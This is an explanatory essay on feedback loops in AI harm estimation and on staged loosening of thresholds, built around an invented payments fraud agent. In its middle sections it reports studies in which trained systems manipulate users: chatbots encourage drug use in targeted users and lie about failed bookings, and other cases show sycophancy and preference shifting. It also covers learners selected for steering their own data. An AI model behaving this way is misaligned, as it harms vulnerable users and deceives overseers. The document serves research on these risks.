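The proof has two short steps. First, on the recorded data, an alternative model can beat the deployed ones by at most Regret_T/T on average. Second, each recorded case is a random draw from the distribution produced by the model deployed at the time, so the gaps between recorded and expected errors average out to zero. Neither step requires people to respond smoothly, so the result also covers thresholds. It also covers several companies whose models affect each other's data, if each company has sublinear regret.

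Allowing a mixture is necessary because a single stable model may not exist. Even when one does, finding it under strong feedback can be computationally intractable.

The threshold example shows that this kind of stability guarantees little. If the company keeps refitting to all past data, its prediction hovers around 8 and the agent holds requests in about two rounds out of five. Fraud averages 8 per 1,000, and in hindsight no fixed prediction would have fitted the records better than 8. But if the agent had held requests in every round, fraud would have been 5 per 1,000. Regret doesn't measure this difference, because it compares models on the data the company recorded and ignores what a different model would have caused. Farina and Perdomo also cite earlier work with examples in which the stable solution has the highest error of all when each model is tested on the data it produces.

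### A penalty that makes the model understate harm

Hardt's 2026 paper, which also showed how to estimate b and s from two refits, makes retraining settle under strong feedback by penalising large predictions. The developer adds δ times the squared prediction to the error when fitting the model. Each refit then gives

$$q_{t+1} = \frac{s + b\,q_t}{1+\delta},$$

and the predictions settle at s/(1 + δ − b) whenever the size of b is below 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore works for feedback of any strength. With δ = 1, the model that alternated between 10 and 0 settles at about 3.1.

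Hardt notes that the method preserves the ranking of alternatives rather than the absolute numbers. This may be fine for a website that ranks videos, but a harm model has to get the numbers right. With δ = 1 and b = −0.5, the payments model settles at a prediction of 4 frauds per 1,000, while actual fraud is 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. Once the model has settled, actual harm is 1 + δ times the prediction, whatever b is. Without the penalty, actual fraud would be only 6.67 per 1,000. The penalty raises it by lowering the predictions, which causes the agent to hold fewer requests.

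The company can correct the 4, but the right correction depends on the question:

| Frauds per 1,000 | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Model output | The prediction that the agent acts on |
| 8 | 4 × (1 + δ) | Actual fraud while the agent acts on 4 |
| 6.67 | 4 × (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b) | The prediction that would come true if the agent acted on it |
| 10 | 4 × (1 + δ − b) | Risk without action |

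Only the correction to 8 works if the company doesn't know b. The company can use 8 to forecast losses, but shouldn't give it to the agent as a prediction. If the agent acted on 8 instead of 4, fraud would fall to 6 and the forecast would be wrong again.

Even the ranking can change when feedback differs between groups. Suppose a second group has a risk without action of 9 per 1,000, and holding its requests doesn't reduce that risk because customers send the money another way. Its b is zero, so its penalised prediction settles at 4.5, above the 4 for the high-risk group. The agent would then prioritise the second group, even though its risk without action is lower. Hardt allows for such differences and shows how to recover b separately for each kind of case, as long as the feedback stays constant over time.

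Hardt also studies language models trained partly on their own output. The same mathematics applies if the payments company labels some requests with the model's own verdicts, which is tempting because held requests have no outcome. Suppose 90% of the labels for every kind of request come from the current model and 10% come from reliable investigations. If the company trains only on the newest labels, the model's error shrinks by 10% per round, so halving it takes about seven rounds. If the company also keeps all the old labels, progress slows until each doubling of the number of rounds removes only about 7% of the remaining error. Keeping old data helped stop the swings when b was −1.2, but here it preserves the model's early mistakes.

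### Worlds that respond slowly or remember

The basic theory assumes that people respond fully to each new model and forget the previous ones. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) instead lets each new data distribution depend on both the current model and the previous distribution. For example, some loan applicants may still be responding to a bank's old rules when the bank changes them again.

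Memory can prevent retraining from settling. In one of their examples,

$$\text{new outcome} = 1 + \varepsilon \times \text{previous outcome} + \varepsilon \times \text{prediction}.$$

Retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous outcome, so the two effects add up to 2ε. The predictions settle only if ε is below ½, whereas in a world without memory ε need only be below 1.

But a slow response can also help when predictions lead to prevention. In the payments example with b = −1.2, suppose the fraud rate moves only halfway to its new level before each refit. The predictions are then 10, 5, 4.5 and 4.55, the same as with the penalty on change. A developer therefore needs to know how people respond as well as how quickly.

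A slow response also makes early refits misleading. Suppose the agent immediately cuts fraud from 10 to 5 per 1,000, but within six months fraudsters find ways around it and the rate climbs back to 7.5. A company that refits after one month will fit its model to the rate of 5 and hold fewer requests, just as fraudsters are learning to get past the agent.

Brown and colleagues analyse a delayed version of retraining, which keeps the same model in place until the data stop changing, then refits it. Their general guarantee requires more rounds of deployment for delayed retraining than for ordinary retraining. When groups of people simply respond at different speeds, the two methods take about the same time, and the delayed version needs fewer refits. How long to wait depends on the application. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic may settle within hours of a change in navigation advice,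 while loan applicants may take years to adapt. In a fast-moving field such as fraud, outside conditions may change before people have finished responding.

A company can also keep updating a model without deploying every update. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared deploying after every new case with collecting many cases between deployments. In their simulations, frequent deployment generally worked better when feedback was weak, and infrequent deployment when it was strong. This is a good reason to choose the release schedule separately from the training schedule.

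### Retraining, modelling the response or leaving the model alone

For the invented company, the best choice may be not to retrain the model. The first model's prediction of 10 is still a correct estimate of the risk without action, so the drop in recorded fraud to 5 is no reason to lower that prediction.

The estimate will go out of date if outside fraud changes, so the company should check it against an untouched sample. If that sample shows 12.5 frauds per 1,000, the company should refit the model to it. Retraining on an untouched sample largely avoids the cycles described above, because the agent's holds don't affect those outcomes. (It can still affect who sends requests in the first place.)

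Ordinary records are better suited to forecasting losses. If the agent never acts on the forecast, refitting the forecasting model doesn't change what the agent does, so the company can refit the model as often as it likes. Keeping separate models for the agent's decisions and for the budget is therefore safer.

Modelling the response is useful when the company wants to know what would happen under a threshold it has not tried. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method that deploys a range of models, uses the results to estimate the distribution map, and then searches for the best model under that estimate. More data reduces random error but can't correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the response, such as a straight line where the true response jumps at a threshold. Evidence for such methods is also limited. The survey found no real-world dataset of how people respond to a range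 of deployed models, and most experiments add an artificial response to ordinary data.

The company should therefore plan for a range of responses. If b could be anywhere from −0.3 to −0.7, acting on a prediction of 10 frauds per 1,000 would leave between 3 and 7, and a cautious company would budget for 7.

When the harm is too severe to leave a sample of requests untouched, the company may have to refit the decision model to records from normal operation. It can pool records from several rounds or penalise large changes to keep the model from swinging between rounds, but neither method recovers what the risk would be if the agent didn't act. A lower risk estimate after the refit shouldn't by itself allow the agent to hold fewer requests, since the agent may have caused the drop.

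## When the system can change what it is scored on

The changes described so far have been side effects of deployment, but such changes can also raise a system's score. If developers score a model on prediction error, it can do better by predicting more accurately or by making the world easier to predict. If they score it on users' approval, it can do better by giving better answers or by making users easier to please. Researchers say a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would improve its score, whether or not the system wants anything.

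In the invented payments example, changing who the customers are improves the score far more than predicting better. One request in nine comes from the high-risk group, where 10 requests per 1,000 are fraudulent, compared with 1 per 1,000 for everyone else. These figures ignore the fraud that the agent stops. A model that predicts 2 per 1,000 for everyone has an average squared error of 0.001996. A model that tells the two groups apart lowers this to 0.001988, an improvement of 0.4%. But if the agent holds so many legitimate payments that the high-risk customers all leave, the error drops to 0.000999, about half the original. The company has then lost a ninth of its requests, 99% of which were legitimate.

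The earlier split into direct and indirect effects separates these two sources of improvement. The direct effect of a new model is the change in error on the data that the old model produced, and the indirect effect is the change in error that comes from the new model making the data easier or harder to predict. Refitting to a fixed set of records optimizes only the direct effect. A search for the performatively optimal model optimizes the sum, so it counts a drop in error the same whether the model predicts better or makes the world more predictable.

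### How a training method can reward steering

Developers can reward steering without meaning to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there. They built two small tests to see which training methods reveal such incentives.

In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next round easier. In the second test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. It gains half a point in the current round by defecting, or a full point in the next round by cooperating. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect.

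Simple learners almost always ignored the future benefit, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed both tests, although the scoring method had not changed. A copy that had made its own next round easier scored better, so the training kept it. A company that runs several versions of a harm model and keeps the one with the lowest live error selects in much the same way.

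Cooperation can also arise without selection. Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating in three of five runs when it was also set to count only the current reward. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation and high rewards occur together in its data.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service where seeing an article increases a user's interest in the topic, and users who like the top article come back more often. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so a weak prototype could pass a safety test that a better version would fail. The researchers built users' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how common the problem is in real services.

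Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. It nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the two small tests but did not work in the news simulation.

### Recommenders that change what people want

Training a recommender to maximise engagement over many steps rewards it more directly for changing its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose preferences move towards what they expect to be shown. Some preferences also make these users more predictable, and so easier to engage.

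The table gives the total engagement value of the items users chose, judged in three ways. "Natural" preferences are those the same users would have developed with random recommendations.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Recommender that looks one step ahead | Recommender that plans ahead | Recommender that plans ahead, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
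| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users' natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that plans ahead scores best on the usual measure, in the first row, but its choices scored slightly below zero by the standards users started with. The penalised version does well in the other two rows because the researchers trained it on all three measures, so its 30% loss of engagement is the more informative result.

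A company would want to know this before launch, when it can't observe the new preferences. The researchers therefore trained a model of the users on 7,500 sequences of choices made under other recommenders. This model ranked the new recommenders correctly but overestimated the score of the worst one. When the researchers trained an unpenalised recommender against the user model, its estimated combined score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimated and true scores were close (15.15 and 15.52). A harm estimate is least reliable when a system has been optimised against the same model that produces the estimate.

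The users here were simulated too, and the researchers chose a setting that rewards manipulation. Real preferences are also harder to define than a direction on a dial.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Language models can learn to be selective about whom they manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model behaved well at first in nearly all the tests, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and violence in therapy-style conversations with users who rewarded this. It also told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

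In one version of the therapy test, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation, and behaved properly with everyone else. Someone who reads 100 random conversations with such a chatbot has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Complaints would not reveal much, because these users give the harmful replies a thumbs-up. In the earlier formula for recorded losses, the chatbot has raised the frequency of harm and lowered the share that anyone detects.

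Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking test the chatbot went from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

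The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it is not limited to one chatbot. The main weakness is that the feedback was simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that some of it is unrealistic, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority of users. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which chatbots learned to mislead human raters about whether answers were correct.

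### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a similar training signal contributed to a failure in a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

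The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy, because its measures included the same kind of ratings that the training had rewarded.

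By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the user trial looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users.

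The case is strong evidence that approval can rise while a system gets worse. It is weaker evidence of manipulation, because OpenAI describes a model that pleased users as they already were, and its accounts don't establish that the model changed users or singled out vulnerable ones. The added rating signal was only one of several changes, so how much it contributed to the problem is uncertain.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if users tire of flattery. But a system scored over a longer period also has more time to raise its score by changing what satisfies them.

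### Whose values should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an AI that can show someone conspiracy theories. The person doesn't want them, so the first one scores −100, but seeing it turns the person into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. The total after three steps is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of satisfaction as it occurs will choose to create a believer.

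A one-step system would not do this, but it would choose clickbait, which gets attention now and reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but no single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

This is a problem for any value model used to measure harm. Once using the system has changed users' values, ratings from before the launch are out of date, but new ratings come from people the system has influenced. Neither set is an obvious standard, and there is a serious objection to each proposed alternative.

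Judging everything by a person's initial preferences removes the AI's direct reward for changing those preferences. However, it can hold people to views they have good reason to abandon, and it can make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves the initial wish pushes the person into poetry and keeps them there, even though they now rate that life at −10 points per step.

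Another proposal is to predict how the person's preferences would have changed without the system, and judge the system by those preferences. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but gives the system no credit for bringing about better changes, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The prediction is also hard to check, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. The 2022 recommender study, for example, used random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender.

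Reflective endorsement relies on what people would approve of after thinking it over. The simple version is to ask them afterwards, which rewards any influence that ends in approval, including successful manipulation. A more demanding version is to estimate what they would want with better information and fewer biases, but someone then has to decide what counts as better information and which version of the person has the authority to judge.

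Developers could also penalise any shift the system causes. But a penalty treats a change of mind caused by a good argument the same as one caused by deception, unless somebody has already listed which changes are acceptable. If the penalty is strict enough to rule out all influence, the system's best policy is often to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues themselves suggest allowing only policies that every version of the person, before and after any change, considers at least as good as inaction. This rule has the same weakness, since only inaction passes in the conspiracy example.

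They conclude that there may be no definitive answer, though acceptable compromises may be possible. For a harm model, I would score outcomes by both the old and the new values and report the two scores separately. A large gap between them shows that the estimate depends on a moral choice, but not that the influence was bad.

A system's accuracy is also harder to judge when the system has changed its users. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (Kim, 2026) describes an AI that infers anxiety from someone's language and then changes its questions and advice. If the person later reports more anxiety, the AI may have detected it, caused it, or taught the person to describe their feelings that way. Kim proposes having the AI make inferences about three groups of people. The first group wouldn't see the inferences, the second would, and the third would see them and also have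 the AI act on them. Someone who hasn't seen the AI's inferences would do the later assessment. Kim reports no results, but this design would separate effects that a single accuracy score combines.

### Estimators with no stake in their effects

Another approach is to train the harm estimator so that it gains nothing from the effects of its outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of a design called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. Training must not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The paper calls this consequence-invariant training.

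The rule also forbids choosing between saved versions of the model by their error after deployment. This kind of selection caused problems in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Outcomes observed after deployment can be used only as ordinary records in the data for a later training run.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers ask what would happen if the system announced a value q, and treat the announcement as an action in the world. A consistent announcement satisfies

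$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ do(\text{announce } q)\big),$$

where Q is the Predictor's probability for outcome y in context x. For the payments company's high-risk group, with b = −0.5, the only consistent prediction is the 6.67 frauds per 1,000 found earlier.

Sometimes several different predictions would each be correct if announced. In a bank run like Merton's, suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing if the system announces 10%, but a 95% chance if it announces 95%. The expected squared errors are 0.09 and 0.0475, so a system rewarded for live accuracy would score better by announcing 95% and causing the run. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the earlier proposal for Scientist AI, warned that a pure predictor could in effect choose between self-fulfilling prophecies. In the 2026 design, a separate program makes this choice by explicit rules that people can inspect.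 That is an improvement, but somebody still has to write the rules, so the question of whose values count remains.

When no prediction is consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the program can choose one with the smallest mismatch. This could lead to more fraud in the case of the payments agent that holds requests only from groups with a predicted rate above 8 per 1,000. If the system announces 8, the agent holds nothing and fraud is 10, a mismatch of 2. Any higher announcement brings fraud down to 5, but the mismatch is then more than 3. The program would therefore announce 8, which leaves twice as much fraud. To prevent this, the company would need to add a rule about harm.

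The paper's main safety result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. These arguments are reasonable, but the reassurance depends on the values of R and C, which the paper doesn't measure.

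The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several Predictors. It measures danger by what the available evidence implies, so a hazard missing from the data could go unnoticed. The design also requires software that separates established facts from things people have said. The paper specifies what this software must do but doesn't provide a finished method. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside checks on the whole system.

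Removing the incentive does not remove the effects. A fraud model with no incentive to change the outcome still prevents fraud and alters its own future data, so the company still has to measure and monitor these effects. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about preferences, that a system with no incentive to change them also has none to protect them.

Selection can also return over a longer period if a company replaces its harm model whenever the live record looks bad. After several replacements, the company will tend to keep models whose effects make the record look good. Scoring all candidate versions on one untouched sample of requests, drawn from all accounts, would reduce this problem. A version that drives away high-risk customers would then make the sample easier for its rivals too, so it would gain less of an advantage. Context swapping uses the same idea and failed in the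 news simulation, so the company should also track how many legitimate customers leave under each version.

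## Setting limits, widening release in stages and deciding when to revise

After a company settles on a version of its model, it must still decide how much the system may do without a human check. It can't set this limit safely from past records alone, because loosening the limit changes how people behave. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes loosening it in small steps, allowing at each step for how people respond.

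### Loosening a threshold one step at a time

Suppose the invented payments company launches a new service, instant payments. Its staff check every request at first, but the company wants the agent to release the safest ones without a human check. The agent gives each request a safety score from 0 to 1 and releases those that score above a threshold, λ, so at λ = 1.00 it releases nothing. The loss is the share of frauds that the agent releases, and the company wants to keep it within a limit, α.

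In each round, the company runs the agent at the current threshold and collects a batch of cases. It then calculates what loss those same cases would have produced at lower thresholds, and moves to the lowest one that satisfies

$$\underbrace{\hat{R}(\lambda)}_{\text{measured loss}} + \underbrace{c}_{\text{sampling margin}} + \underbrace{\tau\,(\lambda_{\text{current}} - \lambda)}_{\text{response margin}} \le \alpha.$$

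The sampling margin allows for chance in a limited batch of cases, while the response margin allows for people's reactions and grows with the size of the step. Earlier methods of this kind assumed the data would stay the same, so they didn't need a response margin. The rounds continue until the next step would be smaller than a preset minimum.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the company chooses (say 90%), the loss stays within the limit at every threshold along the way. With enough data, the final loss is also no more than a chosen distance below the limit, so the method isn't much stricter than necessary. The main condition is that τ is at least γ, the most that losses can shift per unit of change in the threshold.

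On the old cases, the true loss exceeds the measured loss by at most c. People's response then adds at most γ per unit of loosening. Since τ is at least γ, the left-hand side of the formula is an upper limit on the resulting loss. The company divides the allowed probability of error among the rounds, so the guarantee covers all of them together.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the sampling margin is 0.01. In the first batch, the measured loss rises by 0.1 per unit of loosening, and the company sets τ, the response margin per unit, at 0.2. A step of size x must satisfy 0.1x + 0.01 + 0.2x ≤ 0.05, so the threshold may move from 1.00 to 0.87. Without the response margin, it could move to 0.60. Suppose fraudsters then make their requests look safer, which adds 0.15 per unit of loosening to the loss.

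| | With the response margin | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Loss implied by the old cases | 0.013 | 0.04 |
| Extra loss from fraudsters' response | 0.0195 | 0.06 |
| Actual loss | 0.0325 | 0.10 |

The margin leaves the company some room below the limit, whereas the loss without it is twice the limit. The next batch shows a loss of 0.0325, which allows another step of 0.025, to 0.845. If 0.025 is the preset minimum, the company stops at 0.845, with an actual loss of about 0.039.

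If the company had set τ at 0.4, the first step would have gone only to 0.92, but later steps would have reached nearly the same level because the response margin shrinks as the steps get smaller. Overestimating the response therefore mainly means that the release requires more time and data, while underestimating it can cause harm to exceed the limit.

Each step also tests the company's guess. The old cases implied a loss of 0.013 at the new threshold, but the measured loss was 0.0325, so the response was 0.0195/0.13 = 0.15 per unit. This is only a rough check, since an error of 0.01 in the measured loss would change this estimate by about 0.08.

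### A test on credit applications

Li and colleagues tested the method on real credit records, simulating how applicants would respond. A model estimated each applicant's probability of falling seriously behind on payments. The simulated bank accepted low-risk applicants automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. Applicants could lower their estimated risk by 0.3, and did so whenever that would get them accepted. The test limited the loss to 0.3, used 2,000 cases per round and allowed a 10% probability of failure.

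In this simulation γ was at most 1.38. When τ was 1.38 or more, the loss stayed within the limit, as the theorem predicts. The loss also stayed within the limit at some smaller values of τ, including 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more rounds.

The experiment is good evidence that the procedure has the property proved in the theorem, but weak evidence about real lending. The researchers chose how applicants would respond, so they could calculate how strong the response was, whereas a bank would have to guess. The limit was also loose. Because the researchers balanced the data so that half of the applicants had fallen seriously behind on payments, a loss of 0.3 means automatically accepting 60% of that half.

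The records also include an outcome for every applicant. The method needs these outcomes to calculate the loss at thresholds nobody has tried yet, but a real bank never learns whether someone it turned down would have repaid. The payments company relies on its staff to judge which of the requests they checked were fraudulent. If the staff tend to agree with the agent's score, the measured loss will be too low.

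### Where the assumptions break down

The method has to start from a threshold with no loss. Checking every instant payment by hand meets this condition only because the loss is defined to leave out delays and the frauds that staff miss. A hospital deciding whether to switch on a warning system has no harmless starting point, since patients also come to harm without it. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't return to its starting point.

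People's response also has to be gradual. Suppose a gang must spend $20,000 to find a way past the agent, and can then steal $500 from one in every 1,000 accounts that the agent covers. If the company has a million accounts and tries the agent on 1% of them, the gang could steal only $5,000, so it doesn't attack. The attack becomes profitable when the agent covers more than 4% of accounts. Trials at 1% and 3% would both look excellent, but the company couldn't use either to estimate a value of τ that predicts what happens at 10%.

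The company could pay testers to attack the small trial as hard as criminals would attack the full service. Large steps are easier to justify when nobody is trying to beat the system. When Meta relaxed its code-review threshold from 25% to 50%, it didn't have to worry that programmers would write faulty code to exploit the change.

The harm also has to show up before the next step. Suppose that each time the company measures the loss from instant payments, only a third of the fraudsters' response has appeared. The company will keep loosening the threshold until it reaches about 0.75. Every measurement looks safe, but the loss eventually rises to about 0.062, above the limit of 0.05. To avoid this, the company should wait before each step for late reports to arrive and for people to adapt, even when the early figures are good.

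Finally, the guarantee doesn't cover outside drift, which can push the loss above the limit while the threshold stays where it is.

### Harms that are rare or irreversible

The sampling margin is hard to shrink when harms are rare. For instant payments, it depends on the number of frauds in each batch, not the number of requests. A margin of 0.01, with a 90% guarantee over up to 40 rounds, requires about 4,300 frauds per round. If 2 in every 1,000 requests are fraudulent, collecting that many takes more than 2 million requests before each step.

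Data provide little information about the rate of a disaster that has not happened yet. If n independent cases pass without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million uneventful cases. When there is too little data, the method stays at the safe threshold. This is the right result for a severe harm, although Li and colleagues count it as a limitation.

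The researchers also offer a version that limits the average of the worst losses, which is closer to what matters in a disaster. Limiting the average of the worst 10% requires a response margin ten times as large. In the credit experiment, γ was up to 0.205, so τ had to be at least 2.05. They used 10,000 cases per round because about 94% of applicants caused no loss. By the same formula, limiting the worst 1% would require a margin a hundred times as large.

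When the data can't support a limit on the probability of harm, the company can still limit the size of the harm. If the agent may release at most 1,000 payments an hour, each of no more than $500, the company can lose at most $500,000 before someone can review an hour's figures. This holds however fraudsters respond, as long as they can't get around the cap. The company can also track events that usually come before a disaster, such as when staff stop an attempt to drain many accounts at once. These events are more common than disasters, but they predict disasters less well if attackers change their methods.

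Irreversible harms are a reason to decide before release, using tests and scenarios, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does for biological threats. Loosening a limit step by step and watching for damage is suitable only if the company can tolerate the damage it might see. Even then, the 90% guarantee leaves up to a 10% chance of exceeding the limit at some point.

### Fixing the triggers in advance

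Fybish and Susnjak suggest rating a system by how strongly its predictions change outcomes and how serious the effects are, then matching the level of technical or human intervention to the rating. An agent that can move customers' money is likely to rate high on both, so it needs a formal procedure for revising its harm model.

The company should decide in advance what will trigger a revision. Otherwise, people who want to keep the current threshold can explain away each bad month. The table lists possible triggers for the invented company. The dollar figures apply to its original service, for which it forecast losses of $1.44 per request.

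| Trigger | Level fixed in advance | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are above the forecast | $1.90 per request over 3 million requests | Look for the cause |
| Losses are far above the forecast | $2.36 per request over 3 million requests | Tighten the threshold, then look for the cause |
| Losses are below the forecast | $0.98 per request over 3 million requests | Check for missing reports and for fraud that the agent prevented |
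| People respond more strongly than expected | More than 0.2 per unit of loosening | Stop loosening; raise τ |
| New release | Any change to the agent, its provider or its permissions | Start again from a stricter threshold; record the new version's losses separately |
| New user group | The high-risk group sends more than one request in six | Reweight the forecast; check the group's fraud rate |
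| Attackers change their methods | Payments just below a threshold double within a week, or an official warning appears | Test the agent against the new method |
| No other trigger for six months | Date of the last review | Review the model anyway |

The two levels for losses are based on the typical swing of about 46 cents for the earlier K of 7 million requests. The first level is one swing above the forecast and the second is two swings above it. If the swings follow a bell curve, chance alone will push losses past the first level in about one period out of six and past the second in about one out of forty. The losses of $2.10 in the earlier example would have led to an investigation but not to a tighter threshold.

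A review is worthwhile after unusually low losses, because the company would also see low losses if customers had stopped reporting fraud, and because these are the results most likely to persuade a manager to loosen the threshold.

### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

Anyone on duty should be able to tighten a threshold immediately, since a mistake usually just delays some payments. Loosening it should require approval from someone who did not build the model and whose pay doesn't depend on how many payments go through. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough knowledge, independence and authority to get a model changed.

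Before each step, the company should record the version of the agent, the data, the limit, the two margins and the reasons for choosing them, much as actuaries document their assumptions. It should also record the loss it expects, because a figure written down beforehand is harder to reinterpret when the result is disappointing. If a manager overrules a trigger, the record should include the manager's name and reasons.

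While the model is in doubt, going back to the last threshold that met the limit may not bring harm back within it. Fraudsters who learned to get past the agent at 0.845 will still know how when the threshold returns to 0.87.

Full human review is a safer fallback, but the company can use it only if it still has the reviewers. If it handles 100,000 instant payments a month and each check takes five minutes, full review requires about 8,300 hours a month, or roughly 52 full-time staff. If the company has let most of them go, it no longer has a safe threshold to return to, but it could lower the maximum payment or pause the service for new recipients. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks that urgently need a model before they have finished checking it can similarly limit its use or monitor it more closely.

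The company should also suspend automatic refits until it knows why the losses changed, because a refit could build a temporary distortion into the next model. The agent can keep scoring the requests that staff now decide, so that the company can test a revised threshold on recent cases before it gives the agent any authority back.

### European rules on feedback and monitoring

The EU AI Act has a narrow rule about feedback loops. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must be built to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, education and credit. The rule doesn't cover a model that stays fixed while people adapt to it, and it is unclear from the article whether a model that its developer retrains every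 few months counts as continuing to learn.

The article's broader provisions require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. These systems must also perform consistently throughout their life, at the accuracy the provider declares in the instructions. This could be difficult for a system that prevents harm, unless the provider declares its accuracy on cases where nobody acted.

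The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, under a written plan. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This gives providers a good reason to collect the data needed for a harm model. But the purpose of the analysis is to check whether the system still complies with the Act, and the article doesn't require providers to work out how much of a change in outcomes the system caused. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

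The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The provision setting the new dates doesn't list the chapter that contains Article 72. But Article 72 is for checking compliance with the postponed requirements, so it will probably have little practical effect before they apply.

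The regulation also exempts many older systems. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company's system could therefore stay exempt while its users, its attackers and the harm it causes all change, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The exemption gives the company a reason to delay a redesign that its harm model shows is necessary.

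The hypothetical payments agent would probably fall outside these rules anyway. According to Mondaq's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a system whose main purpose is to detect fraud is not high-risk under draft EU guidelines.

### US rules for medical devices and banks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to fixing a revision procedure in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI-enabled medical device when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, date the current final guidance to August 2025.

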